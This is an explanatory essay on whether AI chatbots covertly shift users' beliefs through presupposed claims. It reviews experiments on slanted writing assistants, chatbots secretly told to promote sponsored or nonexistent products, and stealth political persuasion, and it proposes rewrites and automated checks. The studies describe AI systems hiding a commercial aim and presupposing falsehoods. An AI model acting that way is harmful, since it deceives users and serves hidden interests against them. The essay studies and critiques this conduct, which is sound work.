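The argument concludes that AI systems can change people's beliefs without them noticing. Even if all four premises are true, "without noticing" needs a clear definition, and the effect could be too small to worry about. People often fail to notice that an AI system is biased, but in a large field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed participants' political opinions. None of this research isolated the effect of presuppositions, so any estimate of its total size is still a guess.

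### What the user has to miss

A chatbot covertly influences a user's belief if it makes her more or less confident of something than she would otherwise have been, and she doesn't recognize this as it happens. For example, it might ask her a question that presupposes that seed oils have damaged her metabolism. If the question doesn't affect how confident she is of this, it hasn't influenced her belief, however slyly it was phrased. If she thinks "I suppose it's right about the damage," the influence is open, even though it came from a presupposition.

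The influence is clearly covert if she doesn't notice the claim itself. She might read the question as an offer of tips, and a week later have a vague idea that her metabolism is damaged but be unable to say where she got it.

A mother who clicks "How can I prevent my son's sugar highs?" might instead notice the claim but think it is her own assumption, which would also make the influence covert. But people can be wrong about the source of a claim and still know that somebody is influencing them. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) studied undisclosed AI accounts that had debated people on Reddit. Anyone the accounts persuaded could see that another user was arguing with them, and was wrong only in thinking that user was human.

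Finally, she might not recognize the aim of the influence. Suppose she knows that the chatbot convinced her of the damage, but not that a supplement company told it to. She recognizes the influence, so it isn't covert by this definition. But she is badly mistaken about whose interests it serves, which may be the more serious problem.

People can also notice everything about a message except its effect on them, as Swann's listeners may have done with the interviewer's slanted questions.

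### Three test cases

Suppose the chatbot presupposes the damage only because people often write about seed oils that way. Nobody wants the user to believe it, so no aim is hidden from her. The influence is still covert if she absorbs the claim without noticing it.

If a supplement company had told the chatbot to mention the damage, the wording and its effect on the user could be the same. The company's instruction would make somebody responsible without making the claim harder to notice.

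A presupposition can also be true and useful. For example, a user asks for a chili recipe, and the chatbot tells her to boil the kidney beans hard for ten minutes "to destroy the toxin in them". This presupposes that the beans contain a toxin, which is true of raw kidney beans. If she is wary of undercooked beans from then on without knowing why, the chatbot has covertly influenced her in a way that benefits her.

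So covertness can't be the only thing wrong with the seed-oil question. It is risky even with the beans, because the user now holds a belief she can't trace, and she would have picked it up just as easily if the toxin didn't exist.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A presupposed falsehood gives the user no reasons, but whether it deceives her in the relevant sense depends on whether deception requires an intent to deceive.

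Ordinary usage suggests that manipulation requires intent. An outdated map can send a tourist to the wrong station, but nobody would say that the mapmaker manipulated him. Without a requirement of intent, every honest mistake that a reader fails to notice would count as manipulation, and the word would no longer apply only to people who deserve blame.

The user's judgment fails in the same way whether or not anyone planned the influence. Because an AI system's intentions are hard to determine, *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, without assuming that anyone intended the change. A definition that required intent could also reward companies for not examining their systems closely. For example, a company might avoid examining an app that chooses its suggested questions by clicks and so ends up favoring alarming ones.

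That app is the hardest case for people who think manipulation requires intent. It differs from the outdated map because it keeps the wording precisely for its effect on people. A reasonable compromise is to call wording manipulative if a person, or a process like counting clicks, selected it because it gets around people's judgment. The accidental seed-oil question would then be a mistake, and the supplement company's version would be manipulation. The argument about AI doesn't depend on where we draw this line, since its conclusion is only that beliefs change unnoticed.

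### Writing assistants with a hidden slant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of them had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set the assistant to favor one side without telling the participants.

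In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favored social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of people who had no assistant. The critical assistant moved opinion nearly as far in the other direction. People who spent longer writing still followed the assistant's slant in their posts, so laziness can't fully explain the effect on what they wrote.

The researchers also asked whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant said no, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. If the same is true of presuppositions, a user who already suspects that seed oils are bad for her is the least likely to notice that the chatbot has assumed it.

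Only 20% to 34% of people thought the assistant had affected their argument, but this is weaker evidence of covert influence than it seems. The assistant raised the share who approved of social media by only 10 percentage points, so many of those who said it hadn't affected them may have been right. The question about balance is also ambiguous, because someone can find suggestions reasonable and still see that they are one-sided.

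*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports similar results from two later experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants' views moved almost half a point toward the assistant's position on a five-point scale, and even those who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

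The same suggestions had less influence when people simply read them as plain text, so some of the effect came from people working the assistant's views into their own writing. This makes the experiments more relevant to suggested prompts, where the app's words become the user's message, than to the seed-oil question. The suggestions were visible on the screen and often contained an explicit argument, for example that the death penalty violates the US Constitution. People could therefore see the claims, but they tended not to notice that the suggestions were slanted.

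### Chatbots with a hidden aim

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. They randomly labeled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

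| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

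When the chatbot hid its aim, only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias. But hiding the aim also roughly halved the chatbot's advantage over the search engine. Presuppositions might involve a similar trade-off, in which the wording that users are least likely to notice also changes the fewest minds.

Choosing a free book is very different from believing a false claim about one's health, because a reader loses little by trying a book that a chatbot recommends. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning which books were sponsored. In the groups where the chatbot promoted books, the share who preferred the book to a dollar in cash fell by only about 5 percentage points.

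An experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues involved higher-stakes decisions, such as choosing a weight-loss medication or dealing with criticism at work. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated four options before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option, sometimes a product that didn't exist. These advisers moved preferences toward worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and at least three-quarters of people still called them helpful.

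Recommending a product presupposes that it exists, so recommending invented products is closer to false presupposition than what most of these studies tested. But the advisers also argued for their recommendations. And finding the advisers "helpful" is only weak evidence that people missed the aim, because a customer can find a pushy salesperson helpful.

Hiding an aim may matter less if the argument is good. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on reducing belief in conspiracy theories, the AI worked about as well when people knew it would try to persuade them, and when the researchers removed its instruction to persuade but let it provide facts. It did much worse only when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. This counts somewhat against presuppositions being persuasive, since a presupposition offers no evidence. But the participants already believed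 in the conspiracy theory, and changing a belief probably takes more evidence than forming one.

Visible arguments can provoke resistance. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found that a chatbot that openly opposed whatever people said shifted their opinions more than other chatbots did, but also tended to lower their trust in it. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots with a concealed aim argued about defense spending, and some people with strong views became more attached to those views. A presupposition might avoid these reactions because it gives people less to argue with, though neither experiment tested that.

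### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Most of these studies measured the effect of a single session. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

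The covert arguments moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because chatbot users don't have to read an argument to the end.

This is good evidence that covert influence can be much weaker in everyday use than open influence is in an experiment. Staying covert limits a chatbot because it has to wait for the subject to come up, and people may become suspicious if it keeps returning to the subject.

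However, the average could be small because the policy rarely came up. If it came up for only one person in ten and nobody else was affected, the effect on those people would be about 0.34 standard deviations, almost as large as that of the open conversation. If it came up often for everyone, the covert arguments hardly worked. Either way, such a chatbot would have little overall effect on an election. But which explanation is right matters for presuppositions, because a chatbot takes something for granted in nearly every answer, whether or not the subject is political.

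The experiment also tested opinions about a policy, and people usually base those on their values, their party and arguments they have heard before. A user who has never read about linoleic acid has much less to weigh against a claim about it. The covert chatbot always argued against what people thought, but people probably accept a presupposition most easily when it fits something they half believe.

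*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI could raise their belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it, although a later correction reversed the increase. So false factual claims can sway people who haven't made up their minds. But the AI argued for the theories openly and at length, which is very different from mentioning one in passing.

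### An illustrative estimate

Without a field experiment on presuppositions, the best we can do is a rough calculation:

*extra false beliefs = answers read × share of answers with a false presupposition × extra uptake per presupposition*

To estimate how often readers accept a false presupposition, we can use Loftus's 1975 experiment. The rate of false reports was 13.6 percentage points higher when questions presupposed a nonexistent object than when they asked about it directly, and 20.8 points higher than when the object wasn't mentioned. Suppose somebody reads 1,000 chatbot answers a year, or about three a day, and no answer contains more than one false presupposition. The share of answers with one is unknown, so the table uses three possible values.

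| Share of answers with a false presupposition | False presuppositions read in a year | Extra false beliefs, compared with a direct mention | Extra false beliefs, compared with no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 100 | 13.6 | 20.8 |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Changing the comparison raises the result by about half, while changing the share from 0.1% to 10% multiplies it by a hundred. Uptake also varied little across Loftus's five objects, from 10 points for the barn to 18 for the woman with the carriage. So if the laboratory figure is roughly right, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the share, which nobody has measured in ordinary chatbot answers.

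Even at the 0.1% share in the lowest row, 100 million people each reading 1,000 answers a year would form 13.6 million more false beliefs than with a direct mention. Most might be as trivial as a mistaken belief about a barn, and together they might not favor any one view. It would be more worrying if one popular chatbot kept presupposing the same falsehood. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of research on chatbot design, warn that "embedded assumptions" and other small nudges can compound, but they don't measure how much.

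The formula treats every false presupposition as a new claim with the same chance of being believed, so it doesn't account for the effects of repetition. The tenth mention of seed-oil damage can't give a user a false belief she already holds, though it might persuade her if the first nine didn't.

### Why the laboratory figure may not carry over

Loftus's students had to read every question to answer it, whereas chatbot users can skim. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. An experiment that shows the message to every participant largely ensures that they receive it. If users take in only half of the false presuppositions on their screens, every figure in the table halves.

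The students were also trying to remember details of a short film they couldn't watch again, and they had no reason to care whether it contained a barn. A user can look up seed oils, and she may care a lot about her metabolism. Some of the students' false reports may not have been beliefs.

Tadepalli (2026) gives a broader reason to doubt figures from experiments, arguing in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI systems out-persuade expert humans in studies but that this power hasn't shown up in the real world. This is a fair challenge to predictions that chatbots will swing elections. It is weaker evidence against influence through presuppositions, because scattered false beliefs about cooking oil or sugar would be hard to spot even if millions of people had them.

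The laboratory figure could also be too low. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others knew it was an AI, but an AI wrote all the replies. People argued less with a partner they believed was an AI, and it persuaded them more. They tended to think an AI couldn't change its mind, so they saw little point in arguing. A user who thinks this way may not bother to ask "Wait, what damage?" But the AI in those experiments gave its opinion openly, so the experiments don't show that people would accept more of its presuppositions.

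A field experiment could replace most of this guesswork without misleading anyone. Researchers could give people a chatbot for eight weeks, as Velez and colleagues did, and have it presuppose obscure but true facts, such as that kidney beans contain a toxin, when it answers a random half of the users. In a later survey, the researchers would test all the users on those facts and ask how they knew them. If the users who got the presuppositions knew more of the facts but couldn't say where they had learned them, that would be good evidence of covert influence. True claims might be easier to absorb than false ones, but if the facts were obscure enough, few users could tell them from false claims.

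## Making presupposed claims visible

A false presupposition can get past a user because she doesn't notice it, doesn't check it or doesn't object to it. Warnings and training are meant to help people notice more. Fact-checking tools can do some of the checking, and plainer wording makes it easier to object. Most of the evidence is about warnings and instructions to look for errors, which help less than one might hope, so changing what the chatbot writes may be more effective.

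### Rewriting the seed-oil question

The table gives four versions of the chatbot's question about seed oils.

| Wording | What the user can easily dispute |
|---|---|
| "Would you like tips for reversing the damage seed oils have done to your metabolism?" | Nothing, since it only asks whether she wants tips |
| "Seed oils have damaged your metabolism. Would you like tips for reversing the damage?" | Whether there is any damage |
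| "Some people worry that seed oils cause inflammation, because the body can turn linoleic acid into arachidonic acid. It converts only about 0.2%, though, and I know nothing about your metabolism. Would you like tips for choosing a cooking oil?" | Whether the figure is right, and whether the chatbot has left out better evidence |
| "Would you like tips for choosing a cooking oil?" | Nothing, but there is no longer a claim about damage to dispute |

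The second version makes the claim easier to notice and to deny. But it doesn't help the user check the claim, and readers of the Nazca story found a plainly asserted claim roughly as credible as one presupposed by "aware".

The third version gives her something to look up. It also leaves out the claim that seed oils have damaged her metabolism, because the chatbot has no evidence for it. The main benefit of stating a claim with its evidence is probably that the writer has to look for evidence. Unless she asked about health, the fourth version is even better, because it's short and doesn't raise the idea of damage.

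Softer wording is a poor substitute for stating the claim openly. "Any damage seed oils may have done" doesn't presuppose damage, but it still suggests that there might be some. In Swann's study, listeners drew conclusions about a stranger from the slant of an interviewer's questions alone.

An app could also make objecting easier by putting a "What damage?" button under the original question, next to "Yes" and "No thanks". Many apps already suggest replies, so this would be easy to try, though nobody seems to have tested it.

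### Which presuppositions to state

A chatbot can't state everything its answers presuppose. "Put the pan back on the heat when the onions have stopped sizzling" presupposes that there is a pan and some onions, that the pan was on the heat before, and that the onions were sizzling. A recipe that spelled all of this out would be hard to read, and readers would easily miss any doubtful claim among the obvious ones.

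A reasonable rule is to state a presupposition separately if it is new to the user, contested and relevant to something she is deciding. The claim that seed oils cause damage meets all three conditions. The fact that a colleague has a cat doesn't, because nobody disputes it. Many cooks don't know that raw kidney beans contain a toxin, and it matters to them, but it isn't contested, so a recipe can mention it in passing.

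The rule has two gaps. If a mother asks how long a sugar high lasts, the rule wouldn't require the chatbot to mention the claim that sugar highs exist, because that claim isn't new to her. Chatbots therefore also need to correct users' false premises, at least when they affect a decision. The second gap is harder to close, because a chatbot trained on text in which seed oils are always harmful may not recognize that claim as contested. Something other than the chatbot's first impression has to determine whether a claim is contested.

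### Telling people to look for errors

The Moses illusion is a good test of whether people can protect themselves from false presuppositions, because they usually know the right answer. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave people 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or detail. They told people that some questions might be unanswerable and included "unanswerable" as an option for every question. In the first experiment, 98 students still answered 49% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. In the second, 200 people online did so 53% of the time, and excluding questions about facts they didn't know barely changed that rate.

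Paying students by results didn't help much either. In a third experiment, some students gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12. They fell for 40% of the faulty questions, compared with 48% of those who weren't paid by results. The effect was small (d = 0.28, or about a quarter of a standard deviation), and the students paid by results didn't get significantly more answers right overall.

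Extra time helps more, but people still miss many errors. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025), 100 people first had five seconds to answer each question while remembering a pattern of crosses, and they caught 20.4% of the faulty questions. When they saw each question again with no time limit, they caught 35.9%. Even when people missed an error under time pressure, they tended to be less confident than when they answered an ordinary question. They may have had a faint sense that something was wrong, and a chatbot user who had that sense could look the claim up. However, Yazan and colleagues found that people checked a chatbot's wrong answers no more often than its right ones.

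Expertise also gives only partial protection. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked graduate students in biology and history questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) Students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later, but they still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined. An article in The Conversation describes biology graduate students trying to answer how many atoms of oxygen go with the "two atoms of helium" in water.

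These experiments probably overstate how well people would notice false presuppositions in a chatbot's answers. Half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions were faulty, and Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people catch errors better when errors are more common. If only one chatbot answer in a hundred contains a false presupposition, a user who starts out alert will soon have little reason to stay alert.

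### Correcting errors while reading

People do better when they have to correct a text than when they only watch for mistakes. In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013), students read a 19-page story in which characters made true and false claims, for example that seat belts do or don't save lives. The students then judged whether statements on the same topics were true in real life. Their error rate was 14.5% on topics where the story's claims were true and 29.4% where they were false. Another group, who read an unrelated story, also made errors 14.5% of the time, so the false claims caused the extra errors.

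Rapp and colleagues then gave a new group pencils and told them to correct any mistakes they found. The gap between the two kinds of topic shrank from about 15 percentage points to 4. This is encouraging, but each group had only 28 students, and the reduction was significant in only one of the three analyses.

The students corrected about half the false claims. They later made errors on 10.7% of the topics they had corrected and 26.4% of those they had missed (d = 0.62). The 26.4% is close to the 29.4% for students without pencils, so the instruction seems to have helped only when students caught the mistake. Some of the difference between corrected and missed topics may come from prior knowledge, because students were presumably more likely to correct claims they were already sure were false.

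The claims in the story were assertions, and presupposed claims might be harder to find. Few people would edit a chatbot's answers by hand, but a tool could mark doubtful phrases for them. This can backfire. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) printed phrases in red so that readers would evaluate them. Readers became more likely to repeat the errors later, even when these contradicted well-known facts. The red type marked where to look but didn't identify what was wrong. If an app highlighted "the damage seed oils have done to your metabolism" and left the user to judge it, she might just remember it better. The highlight should come with a correction or a source.

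### Warnings before and after a false claim

Warnings look more promising in research on eyewitnesses. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined studies that warned people after they had received false details, just before the memory test. They measured the effect of misinformation with odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. With a warning, the odds ratio fell from 3.40 to 1.47 for memory of the original details and from 4.84 to 2.10 for acceptance of the false ones.

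Suppose 80% of people who received no misinformation answer correctly. With an odds ratio of 3.40, about 54% of misled people would answer correctly. With the warning, which lowers the ratio to 1.47, about 73% would, so the warning would recover most of the lost accuracy.

The most effective warnings also explained why the false details were there, as researchers do when debriefing participants. Only three studies used such warnings, so the finding is tentative. More specific warnings weren't reliably better in this analysis, but Loftus and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which warnings about particular details worked much better than general ones. They also describe evidence that a warning given beforehand can lose its effect after a long delay, and that one given afterwards may fail if people have encountered the false detail several times. That would be a problem with a chatbot that keeps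 repeating the same claim.

Unlike the seed-oil user, these witnesses had their own memory of the event to go back to. The closest comparison for her may be research on corrections, in which people learn that something they were told earlier is false. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people keep relying on corrected information even when they remember the correction well. A detailed warning about this tendency reduced it but didn't remove it.

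A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" is weaker than any of these warnings. Users can't tell from it which claim is doubtful or why, and they see it so often that they probably stop reading it.

### Teaching people to spot implied claims

Bruno and Harris (1980), in *The effect of repetition on the discrimination of asserted and implied*, trained people to recognize claims that advertisements imply without stating. The participants then heard advertisements and rated claims that the advertisements either asserted or implied. When they heard the same advertisements again two, seven and nine days later, they increasingly recognized the implied claims and rated them as less true than the asserted ones.

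That suggests people can learn to separate stated claims from implied ones. But they had several chances with the same advertisements, while a chatbot's sentences are nearly always new. Also, the training was about implied claims in general, such as the suggestion that a toothpaste that "fights cavities" prevents them, whereas a sentence commits the speaker to what it presupposes. This might make presuppositions easier to teach, since asking "What would have to be true for this question to make sense?" works for most triggers. But training people to watch for one trick may leave them less alert to others.

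### Extracting and checking presuppositions automatically

Software could do this work before the user sees the answer. For the seed-oil question, it would go through these steps:

1. **Find the triggers.** Here, they are "the damage" and "reversing".
2. **Write each presupposition as a full sentence.** Both triggers give "Seed oils have damaged your metabolism." The software can confirm this with the negation test.
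3. **Discard whatever the user knows or nobody disputes.** The fact that she has a metabolism can go.
4. **Split the rest into claims that different evidence could settle.** Research can test whether seed oils damage people's metabolism, but only her own medical information could show that they damaged hers.
5. **Look for that evidence.** The software should record "no evidence found" separately from "false".
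6. **Rewrite the answer.** It can drop the claim, state it with its evidence or leave it alone.

The second step matters because, as Lachenmaier and colleagues found, GPT-4o often left a false premise unchallenged even when it correctly answered a direct question about the same fact. But its direct answers were less accurate when the correct answer was "no", so a checker that relied only on the question "Is this true?" would approve too many false claims. Searching for outside evidence should help.

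Fact-checking systems already do the later steps for ordinary statements. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested SAFE, which checks the facts in a long answer one at a time with web searches. SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts, and the researchers sided with it in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. Those facts had already been separated from the text, so the result doesn't show how well a system would find presuppositions. Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better, but the reasoning models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested still let many false claims pass. Nobody seems to have published a test of all six steps on ordinary chatbot answers.

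Even a good checker could raise too many false alarms. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 presuppositions, of which 10 are false, and the checker catches 80% of the false ones but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It would flag 8 false presuppositions and about 50 true ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. So many false alarms could make a chatbot very annoying to use, and may help explain why *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me* found that poor checking made models worse at answering questions.

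Checking only claims that are new, contested and relevant would help. Suppose this leaves 50 presuppositions, 8 of them false. The same checker would flag about 6 false ones and 2 true ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be right, but 4 of the original 10 false presuppositions would go unflagged.

### Developers' rules on misleading users

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and both sets of guidelines cover more than outright lies. The guidelines work better against deliberate false presuppositions than accidental ones.

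In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic wrote that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone. This rule covers "false impressions intentionally created via technically true statements or selective framings". It clearly also covers a loaded question that Claude knows to be misleading, even though a question isn't strictly a lie.

If Claude presupposes that seed oils damage people's metabolism only because people often write about them that way, it hasn't created the false impression intentionally. But Anthropic also asks Claude to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match the evidence, and taking the damage for granted fails that standard whatever the intention. The case can be less clear when the claim comes from a company's instructions. If a supplement company tells Claude that seed oils do this damage and Claude believes it, the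 company is deceiving the user through a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not mislead users by default, whether by making "intentionally untrue statements" or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. A model that asked the seed-oil question while knowing it had no evidence of damage would be withholding the information the user needs, even though the question, read literally, states nothing and so contains no untrue statement. For the accidental version, the relevant parts of the Model Spec are those on avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty.

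For accidental presuppositions, then, both companies depend on their models being accurate. Only testing can show whether the models are accurate, and a test that scores only what an answer asserts would miss false presuppositions.

### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

One ban in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

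A presupposition could count as a deceptive technique, but it is unlikely to count as a subliminal one, since the user can read every word of it. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission took the view that the ban can cover a system that nobody designed to manipulate people, for example one that learned manipulative techniques from its training data. The ban might therefore cover an app that keeps whichever alarming prompts get the most clicks, if the harm was serious enough.

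The ban almost certainly wouldn't cover an accidental question about seed oils. A single mistake is hardly a technique, and the ban concerns decisions and harm, so it doesn't cover a false belief that doesn't change what the user does.

The supplement company's version is deliberately deceptive, but the ban applies only if it also causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Wasting €30 on capsules probably isn't enough. The ban could well apply if the chatbot presupposes that the user's diabetes medicine has been "making the damage worse" and she stops taking it.
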